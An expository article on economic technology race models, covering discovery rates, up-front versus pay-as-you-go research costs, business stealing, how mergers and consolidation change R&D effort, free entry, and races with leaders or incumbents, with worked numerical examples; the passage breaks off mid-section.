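# Technology race models and how market consolidation changes R&D investment

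## What a technology race model contains

A technology race model describes mathematically how several developers invest in pursuing the same discovery, when none of them knows how long it will take and the first to make it gets the largest reward. Economists built these models to study patents and to learn whether an industry of many independent laboratories makes discoveries sooner than an industry of a few, and at what cost. Later writers applied the models to advanced AI. The question also comes up in merger control. US antitrust agencies challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) counts 41 in which they mentioned effects on innovation as a reason.

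### Two laboratories after one discovery

Genzyme and Novazyme were the only two firms pursuing enzyme replacement therapy for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder, when they merged. The Federal Trade Commission reviewed the merger in 2003 and 2004 and chose not to challenge it. In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) says the Commission's chairman relied on the claim that neither theory nor evidence had established a general causal link between innovation and competition. Shapiro thinks the Commission knew enough to presume harm unless the firms could show an offsetting benefit. Writing down what each laboratory was choosing and what it stood to gain helps clarify their disagreement.

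The players are the two laboratories, and each chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more improves a laboratory's chance of early success but does not guarantee a date. The standard measure is the discovery rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate. It is the chance per unit of time that a laboratory succeeds, given that nobody has succeeded yet. A laboratory with a discovery rate of 0.5 a year has about a 0.14% chance of succeeding on any given day if neither laboratory has succeeded before then. Its chance of succeeding within the first year is 39% rather than 50%, and its expected wait is two years.

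The usual assumption is that the rate stays constant as long as spending does. The time to discovery then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that a laboratory with rate x has not succeeded by time t is e^(−xt). If two laboratories each have a rate of 0.5 per year and succeed independently, the probability that neither has succeeded by time t is e^(−0.5t) × e^(−0.5t) = e^(−t), the same as for a single laboratory with a rate of 1. Independent discovery rates therefore add up to an industry discovery rate, and the expected time to the first discovery is its inverse, here one year instead of the two expected for either laboratory alone.

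Each laboratory's chance of winning is its share of the industry rate, because whenever the discovery is made, the probability that a particular laboratory made it is proportional to that laboratory's rate. Two equal laboratories each have a one-in-two chance. If one had a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the expected wait would still be a year, but the faster one would win nine times in ten.

Adding the rates is correct only if the laboratories succeed or fail independently. Two laboratories that follow the same plan, and so succeed or fail together, are no faster than one. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, makes a similar point about policy, that a race speeds up discovery when the contenders have different ideas for solving the problem and wastes money when they duplicate each other's work. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, relaxed the independence assumption and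 found that the number of active competitors falls as their uncertainties become more closely correlated.

The exponential form also gives a laboratory that has worked for three years without success the same prospects as one that has just started and spends at the same rate. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, the knowledge that firms have built up through past research is then irrelevant to their current effort. The race is called memoryless, and no firm can be ahead in it. Vickers concedes that such models are not properly models of races, since past efforts count in a real race, but he uses them because they are tractable.

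### Prize, discounting and equilibrium

The prize is how much more a developer gets from winning than from losing. Many models set the loser's reward at zero, as if a perfect patent shut it out. That assumption would have been too extreme for Pompe disease, where, as Shapiro notes, a sufficiently superior second treatment could still have taken profitable sales from the first. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) separates the two rewards. A firm "succeeds" when it perfects the device and "wins" when it does so before any rival, and an imitator receives a smaller payoff than the innovator. In her model, a larger reward for imitation slows research but does not stop it, even when imitators earn as much as innovators, because a firm that waits may find that no rival succeeds within the planning period.

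Discounting puts a price on delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a reward of 100 that arrives in a year is worth about 95 today. With a loser's reward of zero and a research bill that falls due at the start, the expected payoff of laboratory 1 is

x₁V / (r + x₁ + x₂) − c(x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two discovery rates, V is the reward at the date of discovery, r is the discount rate and c(x₁) is the cost of running at rate x₁. (Loury, whose model this is, writes V for a yearly flow of income, so that his reward is worth V/r.) The fraction adds up, over all possible dates, the chance that laboratory 1 makes the discovery on that date with nobody before it, times the discounted reward. The discount rate and the rival's discovery rate sit side by side in the denominator. Impatience and rivalry both reduce what a laboratory can expect from a given effort.

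In some models, laboratories pay for research as they go instead of up front, and stop paying when any of them succeeds. This assumption about payment can reverse the effect of an extra rival on each laboratory's effort.

Finally, the models need a rule for how the laboratories choose. They use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In an invented example, the reward is 100, the discount rate is 5%, and the upfront cost is 50 times the square of the discovery rate, so each further increase in speed costs more than the last. If one laboratory runs at a rate of 0.5 a year, the other does best at very nearly 0.5 too, so in equilibrium both run at about 0.5. Each spends about 12.5, and the expected wait for a discovery is about one year.

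The laboratories choose their effort once and never revise it. In a memoryless race this simplification matters less than one would expect, because a day without a discovery leaves everyone where they started. Reinganum let firms plan a path of effort over time. Vickers reworked her game so that it discounted the reward in the same way as the costs and had no final date. In equilibrium, firms then kept their effort at a constant rate, identical to that of the simpler model in which they choose once and pay as they go.

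### Business stealing and the joint-profit benchmark

In the same example, the equilibrium is bad for the laboratories as a group. Suppose one laboratory is running at 0.4 and its rival at 0.5. Moving up to 0.5 would cost the slower laboratory 4.5 and raise its expected reward by 5.5, so it makes the move. But the rival's expected reward falls by 5.0. Only 0.5 of the first laboratory's gain comes from having the discovery sooner. The other 5.0 is business stealing, the part of a developer's gain from investing that its rivals lose.

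A single owner of both laboratories would take that loss into account. The joint-profit benchmark is the choice that maximises the developers' combined payoff, which here means running each laboratory at about 0.22. Spending drops from 12.5 to 2.3 per laboratory, the expected wait grows from one year to 2.3 years, and the combined payoff rises from 70 to 85. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed more generally that when the number of firms is fixed, each invests more than the joint optimum because it ignores how its speed lowers the others' payoffs.

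The benchmark does not directly account for patients. At a 5% discount rate, the owners lose little by waiting, but people with a progressive disease may lose much more. The reward can also be smaller or larger than the discovery's value to society. An inventor rarely captures everything that buyers gain from a major invention. But as Shapiro observes, a firm that beats an independent rival to the same product contributes only the value of the product's earlier arrival, and its reward may be far larger. So "too much research" in a race model often means too much for the developers, and whether it is also too much for everyone else needs a separate argument.

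### Four things called consolidation

Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent decision-makers. People use the word for at least four different changes, and distinguishing them requires adding a third laboratory to the example. The table keeps the example's reward, discount rate and cost formula. The first four rows show equilibria, or the owner's best choice where one owner decides everything. The last row assumes a fixed level of total spending.

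| Arrangement | Spending per laboratory | Industry spending | Expected time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent laboratories | 10.9 | 33 | 0.71 years |
| One closes, two independent ones remain | 12.5 | 25 | 1.00 years |
| All three continue, two under one owner | 6.1, 6.1 and 11.9 | 24 | 0.84 years |
| All three continue under one decision-maker | 1.4 | 4 | 2.0 years |
| The original 33 goes to two equal laboratories | 16.4 | 33 | 0.87 years |

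When one laboratory closes, its approach disappears and the survivors adjust. When two laboratories continue under one owner, every approach survives, but the owner slows both to stop them racing each other, and the outsider speeds up a little. Putting all three under one decision-maker removes business stealing and produces by far the largest change in the table. Regrouping a fixed stock of money, staff or equipment into fewer firms changes only how effort is organised, since total effort stays the same by assumption.

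The regrouping row depends heavily on the cost formula. Each laboratory in the example has diminishing returns from the first unit of spending, so the same money achieves less in two places than in three. With large fixed costs, or with increasing returns at small scale, fewer and bigger laboratories could be faster. If the new firms kept all three research units running as before, the expected wait would stay at 0.71 years. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, whose model Vickers reviews, had a planner choose both the number of laboratories and the effort in each. The planner's solution includes running each laboratory at the scale where the average cost per unit of discovery rate is lowest. The best number of laboratories for an industry therefore depends partly on its research technology.

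A claim that consolidation "reduces R&D" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it means spending per laboratory, industry spending or expected time to discovery, because these need not change together. In the table, closing one laboratory raises spending in each of the others, lowers it in the industry and delays the discovery. If two laboratories instead come under common ownership, the industry spends slightly less than after a closure, but the discovery comes about two months sooner, because three laboratories making a moderate effort cost less than two making an intense one.

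These calculations also assume that the reward stays at 100 no matter which firms remain in the market. Real mergers usually change the reward, since a merged firm may face less competition when it sells the product. The figures are illustrative, and other costs or discount rates would give different gaps.

### Where the question came from

The debate predates the models: in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter attacked the idea that an industry of many small firms is ideal. He argued that new methods and products are hardly conceivable if competitors can enter perfectly and immediately, because such entry would eliminate the profits that reward innovators. He added that small competitive firms were often technically inferior, and he called the large-scale enterprise the "most powerful engine" of progress. His evidence was the historical growth of output under big business,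 but he admitted that nobody could prove the connection by experiment.

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the opposite conclusion by calculation. He compared the value of a cost-saving invention to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry with its value to a monopolist. The monopolist gains less because the invention would displace profits it already earns. Even the competitive incentive never exceeds the benefit to society and often falls short of it. But Arrow's monopoly is unusual in that only the monopolist can invent, so it has no rivals to race. He classed a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge with their own inventions as closer to competition.

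Shapiro holds that Schumpeter's and Arrow's positions are compatible, and he seems right. Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not. Schumpeter was concerned with the first profit, which the firm can earn after it innovates, and Arrow with the second, which it already earns before innovating.

Neither of them described rivals who choose their research effort in response to one another. Nor did the models that Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz developed in the 1970s, in which one firm plans its research in detail and takes its rivals' behaviour as given. In Loury's 1979 paper, every firm chooses its own research effort, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum followed with similar models within three years. Because all the firms in these models choose at once, economists could ask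 what each firm does when one more rival enters.

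## How the number of rivals changes investment in a memoryless race

In Loury's model, each laboratory spends less on research when one more rival enters the race. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and found the opposite. Loury's laboratories pay the whole bill at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay a running cost until any laboratory succeeds. In both models, the industry makes the discovery sooner, on average, when it has more independent laboratories.

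The previous section used x for a discovery rate. These papers start from spending, so x is now a laboratory's spending and h(x) is the discovery rate it produces. The rivals' combined discovery rate is a, V is still the prize, and r is still the discount rate. The slope h′(x) is the extra discovery rate from one more unit of spending. It falls as spending grows, at least beyond some minimum level.

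### Paying up front

If a laboratory pays at the start, its expected payoff is the same as before, in the new notation:

Vh/(r + h + a) − x

It spends until the last unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected reward:

Vh′(r + a)/(r + h + a)² = 1

The left-hand side is the return on a little more spending. When rivals speed up, a rises. This tends to raise the return because a slow laboratory is more likely to lose the prize, but it also tends to lower the return because a given increase in speed improves the laboratory's odds by less. Differentiating the return with respect to a gives an expression with the same sign as h − (r + a). Faster rivals therefore reduce a laboratory's incentive to spend whenever their combined rate plus the discount rate exceeds its own rate.

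With two or more identical laboratories, this condition always holds, because the rivals together are at least as fast as any one laboratory. Each additional rival therefore lowers spending per laboratory, since extra speed adds less to a laboratory's chance of winning. A laboratory with one equal rival raises its chance from 1/2 to 2/3 by doubling its speed. Against nine equal rivals, the same doubling raises the chance from 1/10 to 2/11, about half the improvement for the same money.

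Adding a second laboratory to a field of one can have the opposite effect. For a sole laboratory, a is zero, so the condition compares its own rate with the discount rate alone. A patient laboratory has little reason to hurry until it faces a rival.

Each laboratory slows down when a third or fourth arrives, but the newcomer adds its own discovery rate. Loury shows that the industry rate still rises if extra speed at one laboratory slows the others only slightly. Vickers points out a parallel with an ordinary market in which firms choose how much to produce. If a laboratory's discovery rate is its output, and V divided by (r + the industry rate) is the price per unit, then the payoff above is revenue minus cost. Another seller in such a market raises total output and lowers the price, and each existing seller produces less. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes because more output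 from one firm makes the others want to produce less.

### Paying until somebody succeeds

In Lee and Wilde's model x is spending per year, and the expected payoff is

(Vh − x)/(r + h + a)

The top line is what the laboratory expects to gain per year of racing, minus what it pays per year. The race ends at rate h + a, and dividing by r + h + a turns the yearly figure into a present value. Call that payoff Π. Setting its derivative to zero and rearranging gives

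h′(V − Π) = 1

A laboratory that succeeds collects V but gives up its position in the race, which was worth Π, so it gains only V − Π. For a sole laboratory, Π is close to V because it will almost certainly collect the prize eventually, so it has little reason to spend more. Each additional rival lowers Π, which increases the gain from success and leads the laboratory to spend more. Investments are strategic complements, meaning that more investment by one laboratory makes the others want to invest more. Since each laboratory speeds up and there are more of them, the industry rate rises too.

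Reinganum attributes the disagreement to when laboratories pay for research. If they commit the whole cost at the start, a new rival lowers each laboratory's expected reward but not its expected cost, so each spends less. If they pay as they go, a new rival also lowers the expected cost by shortening the race. She considers the second assumption more realistic, because firms can and would stop work once a rival had secured a perfect patent. In her own model, too, more rivals raise every firm's effort as long as the patent is perfect.

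Real laboratories spend money both upfront and as research proceeds. Vickers sketches a combined model in which a firm buys equipment at the outset and then employs researchers until somebody makes the discovery. Under some simplifying assumptions, equipment and staff either both rise or both fall as the number of firms grows. Theory alone therefore cannot determine whether more rivals raise or lower effort per laboratory in a given industry. The answer depends largely on how much spending a firm can avoid once a rival makes the discovery.

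### The same numbers in both models

A worked example shows how large the difference is. Let h = √x, so that doubling the discovery rate takes four times the money, and let the prize be 10 and the discount rate 10% a year. In the pay-as-you-go model, the condition for n identical laboratories then becomes

(2n − 1)h² − ((n − 1)V − 2r)h − rV = 0

For two laboratories, this is 3h² − 9.8h − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is h = 3.37. The table gives yearly discovery rates for both ways of paying. The last two rows apply the joint-profit benchmark to the laboratories that share an owner, assuming the owner keeps them all open.

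| Arrangement | Up front: per laboratory | Up front: industry | As they go: per laboratory | As they go: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two independent | 1.12 | 2.23 | 3.37 | 6.73 |
| Three independent | 1.05 | 3.14 | 4.01 | 12.03 |
| Two under one owner | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Three, two under one owner | 0.78, 0.78 and 1.09 | 2.66 | 2.87, 2.87 and 3.78 | 9.52 |

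The first rival raises each laboratory's rate in both models. Adding a third laboratory lowers the rate per laboratory from 1.12 to 1.05 in one model but raises it from 3.37 to 4.01 in the other, where laboratories pay as they go. Rivalry also has a far stronger effect on speed in the pay-as-you-go model. Two independent laboratories there expect a discovery in about 54 days, while a single owner of the same two would expect to wait about nine months.

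When one owner controls both laboratories in a two-laboratory industry, the industry rate falls by 80% in the pay-as-you-go model and by 58% in the up-front model. If a third laboratory stays independent, common ownership of the other two cuts the rate by only 21% and 15%, respectively. The independent laboratory speeds up a little in the up-front model, which offsets part of the loss, as in the previous section's example. In the pay-as-you-go model it slows down too, because its rivals are now less of a threat.

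The outsider does well in either case. When laboratories pay as they go, common ownership raises the pair's combined payoff from 3.96 to 4.26 and the outsider's from 1.98 to 2.44. The outsider gains more than the two partners combined and slows down much less than they do.

Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast between the models, since "spending" means a one-off payment in the up-front model and a yearly rate in the pay-as-you-go model. A laboratory that pays more per year may still pay less in total if the race ends sooner. In the example, the expected total cost per laboratory in the pay-as-you-go model, discounted to the start, is 0.81 with one laboratory, 1.66 with two and 1.33 with three. In the up-front model it is 0.53, 1.25 and 1.09. Adding a third laboratory therefore lowers this total in both models, though that may not hold with other cost formulas. A researcher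 who looked at annual R&D budgets and another who looked at the total cost of projects could reach opposite conclusions about the same race.

### Too much research or too little

Suppose first that the prize equals the discovery's full value to society. The joint-profit benchmark is then also the social optimum, and independent laboratories invest more than that because of business stealing. In the example, the two laboratories that pay as they go have a combined payoff of 6.54, while one owner running both would get 8.68. Competition brings the discovery about seven months earlier, but at a 10% discount rate that is worth less than 6% of the prize, and the laboratories spend much more than that to gain those months. Lee and Wilde dispute Loury's findings on spending per laboratory and laboratory size, but his conclusion that a fixed number of firms invest too much still holds under their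 cost assumptions.

Society's gain from an innovation, W, is often larger than the winner's prize. When it is, a single owner always invests too little from society's point of view, because it counts the full cost of research but only part of the benefit. Competing laboratories have the same reason to invest too little, but they also have a reason to invest too much, because each can gain by taking the prize from its rivals (business stealing). These two effects may cancel.

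In the example, W must be very large to cancel them. Two laboratories that pay as they go and compete for a prize of 10 would run at the socially best speed only if W were about 233, or 23 times the prize. In the up-front model, W would have to be about 122. These ratios are so high because delay loses little of the benefit. At a discount rate of 100% a year for both firms and society, the pay-as-you-go threshold drops to about 33, a little over three times the prize. An invention that would lose a large part of its benefit from a year's delay could easily exceed that threshold, so showing that a race is wasteful requires estimating both the loss from delay and how hard the laboratories are competing.

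An industry can also spend too much on research in total while neglecting risky projects. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that the market may pursue research too fast while taking too little risk.

Not all models in this family imply that the number of firms matters. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, measure research by how many projects the market undertakes and how much effort goes into each. In their model, neither depends on the number of firms, and the market does less research than would be best for society. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's assume that each firm has exactly one laboratory, so a new firm always adds a new attempt. If existing firms would have started the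 same projects anyway, counting firms overstates what an entrant adds.

### Free entry

So far the number of laboratories has been fixed. With free entry, new laboratories join until another one would expect to lose money.

In Loury's model, firms keep entering the race indefinitely if research has diminishing returns from the first unit of spending. A small enough laboratory can always expect some profit, however many rivals it has, and profits fall to zero only as the number of firms approaches infinity. Reinganum gets the same result in her model with perfect patents. The number of firms is finite when research has increasing returns at small scale, for instance because a laboratory needs a minimum of equipment before it can do anything useful.

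Loury finds that there are then too many laboratories and each is too small. They stop short of the size at which the discovery rate per unit of money is highest, an outcome economists call excess capacity. Vickers shows that in Lee and Wilde's model each laboratory instead runs beyond that size, which also wastes money.

Loury also concludes that when the prize equals the social value, free entry brings in more firms than society would choose, again because of business stealing. Suppose the pay-as-you-go example had an entry fee of 1. Before the fee, each laboratory expects 1.11 if five enter and 0.91 if six enter, so five enter. Their combined payoff after the fee is about 0.53. A planner who counted the prize as the whole social value would open only one laboratory, for a payoff of 7.19 after the fee. Society would wait about thirteen months for the discovery instead of sixteen days, but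 at a 10% discount rate the wait would be well worth it.

This result is less general than it looks from the example. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, as Vickers reports it, the market may have more or fewer laboratories than the planner would open. They assume that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry discovery rate, much as a small farmer ignores his effect on the price of wheat. Under that assumption, free entry leads every laboratory to run at the efficient size. If firms take their own effect into account, each does too little research.

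### When more firms mean a smaller prize

All these results hold the prize fixed no matter how many firms there are. This assumption suits a perfect patent on a product nobody sells yet better than it suits an industry whose firms already compete for customers, where the number of rivals also determines what winning is worth. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, competition in research increases innovation, while competition in the current product market reduces it relative to monopoly. Adding a firm usually increases both kinds of competition, so the net effect on innovation could be positive or negative. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) describes recent research as reaching much the same conclusion, that the effect of competition on innovation depends on the context.

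Reinganum gives a simple case in which her main result reverses. There is no patent protection, rivals copy the discovery immediately and at no cost, and every firm then sells the same product. With n firms, each earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent holder would have earned alone, which is 44% with two firms, 25% with three and 11% with five. Each firm's research effort falls with every additional rival, throughout the race, because the reward is smaller and a firm with many rivals can hope that one of them will make the discovery.

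She uses the same model to show that the effect of "perfect competition" on research depends on how the term is defined. If it means infinitely many firms racing for a perfect patent, each firm still invests in research. If it means infinitely many firms imitating at once, the reward to each falls to zero and no firm does any research.

Between these extremes, industry research can rise with the first few rivals and fall with later ones, so plotting it against the number of firms gives an inverted U. The shape is better known from industry data, but Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, derive it from Lee and Wilde's race. Their firms already sell the same product, each choosing how much to produce, and race for a method that lowers the winner's unit cost. The innovation is "non-drastic", meaning the losers can still sell something afterwards.

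Let s be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the current unit cost, and let d be the cost reduction. With n firms, the yearly profits are

- s²/(n + 1)² for every firm before the discovery,
- (s + nd)²/(n + 1)² for the winner afterwards,
- (s − d)²/(n + 1)² for each loser.

Delbono and Lambertini distinguish two incentives to do research. The technological incentive is the winner's profit minus the profit a firm earns today. The strategic incentive is the winner's profit minus a loser's, and a sole firm lacks it because it has no rival to lose to. An increase in either incentive raises research effort. If the innovation brings only a small cost reduction, both incentives shrink as the number of firms grows.

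In their inverted-U example, s is 1, d is 0.01 and research is highly productive relative to the discount rate. They report that industry spending peaks at about 0.122 with three firms. The other figures in the table follow from their profit formulas and the condition for each firm's best choice.

| Firms | Technological incentive | Strategic incentive | Spending per firm | Industry spending | Industry discovery rate (three firms = 100) |
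|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | none | 0.004 | 0.004 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0067 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 0.041 | 0.122 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0041 | 0.030 | 0.121 | 115 |
| 5 | 0.0028 | 0.0034 | 0.023 | 0.114 | 125 |

Adding a second firm introduces rivalry and raises spending per firm more than tenfold. Each firm after that lowers every firm's profits, including the winner's, and spending per firm declines. In this example, industry spending peaks at three firms, because beyond that the decline in spending per firm outweighs the spending added by the new firm. Closing one firm and its laboratory would therefore raise industry spending slightly in an industry of five, but reduce it by 18% in an industry of three.

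When the cost reduction is large, with d at 0.5, the winner takes most of the market however many rivals it has. Adding rivals therefore has little effect on the prize, and industry spending increases with every additional firm. The race then behaves much like the one in Lee and Wilde's original model.

Delbono and Lambertini also report a third pattern, in which research is unproductive or firms are impatient and a monopolist outspends any larger industry. That result appears to be a mistake. Their condition for a firm's best choice is a quadratic equation in the square root of spending, and it has one positive and one negative solution. In this case they pick the larger of the two resulting spending levels, which belongs to the negative square root and does not satisfy the condition. It would have the monopolist in their example spending about 0.46 a year to raise a yearly profit of 0.25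 by 0.01, when doing no research at all would leave it better off. With the positive solution, the same example gives industry spending of 2.2, 3.7, 4.1 and 4.0 ten-thousandths for one, two, three and four firms. It too peaks at three. (The same slip affects the monopoly figure in the inverted-U example, which they put at 0.007 instead of 0.004, but not the peak.)

In this example, industry spending peaks at three firms, but the industry discovery rate, shown in the last column of the table, keeps rising with a fourth and fifth firm. Each laboratory has diminishing returns, so a slightly smaller total budget spread over more laboratories leads to earlier discovery. The inverted U in spending therefore does not by itself show that having fewer firms would speed up discovery.

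## Races with a leader or an incumbent

The laboratories in the last section were identical, and past research gave none of them an advantage. Real rivals usually differ. One may be further along in its research, or may already earn money from the product that the discovery would replace. Either difference affects who spends more, and a lead can also reduce the number of competitors without a merger.

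### When a small lead makes the follower quit

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between two firms. Each pays a fixed cost per year while it is active, and its discovery rate rises with the total time it has been active. The research is worth doing for one firm alone, but both firms lose money if neither ever stops. One firm starts slightly earlier, say by a month.

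The follower quits at once, however small the leader's head start. Once a firm has enough experience, its least productive years are behind it, and staying to the end is profitable even if its rival stays too. The leader reaches that point first and will never leave afterwards. The follower would still expect a loss at that date and would have to quit. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for research in the meantime.

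The follower quits even if its chance of winning would have been nearly as good as the leader's, because neither firm can gain experience faster than the other and so the follower can never become the favourite. This leaves one competitor instead of two, although there was no transaction for a merger authority to review.

The result changes if the follower can jump ahead, which Fudenberg and his co-authors call leapfrogging. They consider two ways this could happen. In the first, research has two stages, and a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader does. The former leader may then be the one to quit. In the second, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

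A numerical example illustrates the second case. Suppose the prize is 10, and in each period a firm can advance one step for 1 or two steps for 3. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two steps away. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower could take two, tie, and have an even chance at the prize. That chance is worth 5 and costs 3. But the follower would quit if the leader were certain to take two steps, and the leader would then have spent 2 more than it needed to. So in equilibrium both firms randomize. The leader takes one step 60% of the time, the follower quits 60% of the time, and the follower's expected payoff is zero.

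In Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis, a follower two or more steps behind always quits. The sooner firms can observe their rivals' progress, the smaller the lead needed to make a follower quit, and as the delay disappears, any lead is enough. Firms that start level spend heavily until one pulls ahead, and the leader then finishes alone at a slower, cheaper pace. A larger prize prolongs the heavy spending, and Fudenberg and colleagues regard the extra research as wasteful unless the earlier discovery is worth its cost.

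In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower can also use a riskier research method, with which a single success puts it ahead of the leader. It switches to this method when it is far enough behind. Making the method cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large. When the gap is small, it reduces effort, because a firm loses less by falling far behind and gains less by getting far ahead.

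### A race in two stages

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) lets firms choose how hard to work as well as whether to stay in the race. It takes Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay for research as they do it, and splits the research into two equally difficult stages. The first firm to finish both wins the prize. Finishing the first stage earns nothing by itself, but each firm sees immediately when the other has finished it.

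The solution starts with the last stage and works backwards. At every point, a laboratory raises its speed (its chance per year of finishing its current stage) until the marginal cost of speed equals the value that finishing would add to its position. The table applies their equations to the previous section's numbers, with a prize of 10, a discount rate of 10% and yearly spending equal to the square of speed.

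| Position | Value of the position | Gain from finishing the current stage | Speed | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished stage one | 2.41 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 3.2 |
| Ahead (leader) | 5.99 | 4.01 | 2.01 | 4.0 |
| Behind (follower) | 0.75 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| Both in the final stage | 3.27 | 6.73 | 3.37 | 11.3 |

When both laboratories are in the final stage, the race is identical to the memoryless race. A leader has less to gain from success than a laboratory tied in the final stage, because being ahead is already worth 5.99. A follower's success only brings it level with the leader. If the follower catches up, the next success matters much more to both laboratories, and each also speeds up in response to the other.

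Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both work hardest when they are level in the final stage. When one of them first takes the lead, each may speed up or slow down, depending on the model's parameter values. In most of their simulations in which the follower stayed active, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down, as in the table.

The follower never quits in this example because it can always continue at a low speed for very little money. If each laboratory also had to pay a fixed 2.1 a year to stay open, the follower would quit as soon as its rival finished stage one. The leader would then slow from 2.52 to 1.66 because it had no one left to beat. With a high enough discount rate, the leader would instead speed up after the follower quit, because getting closer to the prize would increase its speed more than the loss of competition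 would reduce it.

Harris and Vickers published a model of a multistage race with uncertain progress in the same year. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) groups it with Grossman and Shapiro's model. In both, a firm's effort depends on how many stages it and its rival have left, and the follower spends less than the leader, so the gap tends to widen. In an earlier Harris and Vickers model with no uncertainty about progress, every firm but one quit at the outset.

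### When knowledge lets the leader relax

Doraszelski objects that these models still ignore most of what a firm has learned, because each stage is memoryless. He also thinks they fit some well-known races badly, such as the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up, but Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft first.

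In his model, current effort u adds to a stock of knowledge z, which may decay as staff leave or forget. The discovery rate is

λu + γz^ψ

where λ and γ measure how much current effort and past research contribute, and ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge contributes as much as the last (ψ = 1), less (ψ < 1) or more (ψ > 1). Setting γ to zero gives the memoryless race.

When ψ is 1 or less, the follower spends more than the leader. The leader's existing knowledge keeps giving it chances of discovery, so the leader can spend less on new research without losing much of its advantage. In one example, the leader begins with 1.5 times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout, and the gap narrows. The follower wins 14% of the races that end almost immediately, but 28% of all races.

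When ψ is above 1, extra knowledge is worth most to a firm that already has a lot of it. A follower with little knowledge may then spend less than the leader and begin to catch up only later. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with ψ equal to 1 and half with ψ equal to 2. The follower always spent more than the leader when ψ was 1, leaving aside a few cases with numerical errors. When ψ was 2, it spent more at every point in only 13% of cases, although the gap closed throughout in 68%.

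Doraszelski's model differs from Grossman and Shapiro's in how it treats past research. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a leader that has finished stage one still has to work to win the prize. In Doraszelski's, past research can produce the discovery by itself, and a firm with enough knowledge would win without further effort. His example is a laboratory growing bacterial cultures, where experiments already under way can succeed without new spending. He acknowledges that if knowledge were useless without current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep spending. Predicting whether a leader will keep up its effort or reduce it therefore requires knowing whether its past work replaces further effort or makes it more productive.

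### What an incumbent stands to lose

A firm can also differ from its rivals by already selling a product. Suppose an incumbent's monopoly is worth 6 without a new technology and 10 with it, and an entrant is pursuing the same technology. The table gives present values for two cases. In the non-drastic case, the old product can still compete with the new one. In the drastic case, nobody buys the old product once the new one exists.

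| | Non-drastic | Drastic |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins | 10 | 10 |
| Entrant wins: entrant's profit | 5 | 10 |
| Entrant wins: incumbent's remaining profit | 2 | 0 |
| Incumbent's gain from winning, compared with no discovery | 4 | 4 |
| Incumbent's gain from winning, compared with losing | 8 | 10 |
| Entrant's gain from winning | 5 | 10 |

If the alternative is that no one makes the discovery, the incumbent gains only 4 because the new profits replace the 6 it already earns, which is the replacement effect Arrow described. The entrant gains 5 or 10.

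If the incumbent would otherwise lose to the entrant, however, it gains more from winning than the entrant does in the non-drastic case, 8 compared with 5. This difference, called the efficiency effect, arises because the incumbent would protect a monopoly worth 10, while an entrant's victory would create two competitors worth 7 in total. The underlying condition, stated in Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* (2004), is that two competing firms cannot earn more together than one firm that controls both technologies. The incumbent therefore always gains at least as much from beating the entrant as the entrant gains from winning. In the drastic case the two gains are equal, and the efficiency effect disappears.

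Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 paper *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* is based on this effect. They assumed that spending determines the date of discovery exactly, which makes the race work like an auction. The entrant would pay up to 5 to be first and the incumbent up to 8, so the incumbent patents the technology just before the entrant could and remains a monopolist. In this example, the incumbent could do this even if its research cost up to 60% more than the entrant's.

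*Persistence of Monopoly and Research Specialization* lists much of the debate that followed. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on winners being unable to sell their patents. Suppose an entrant that won could sell the patent to the incumbent for 7. The incumbent would then end up with 3 after losing, so winning would be worth 7 to it, the same as to the entrant. Whichever firm could do the research more cheaply would win. If that were the entrant, the incumbent would keep its monopoly by buying the technology instead of developing it.

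### Uncertain discovery

Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite result from Gilbert and Newbery by making the discovery date uncertain. With a drastic innovation and laboratories that pay as they go, the incumbent's expected payoff is

(Vh + m − x)/(r + h + a)

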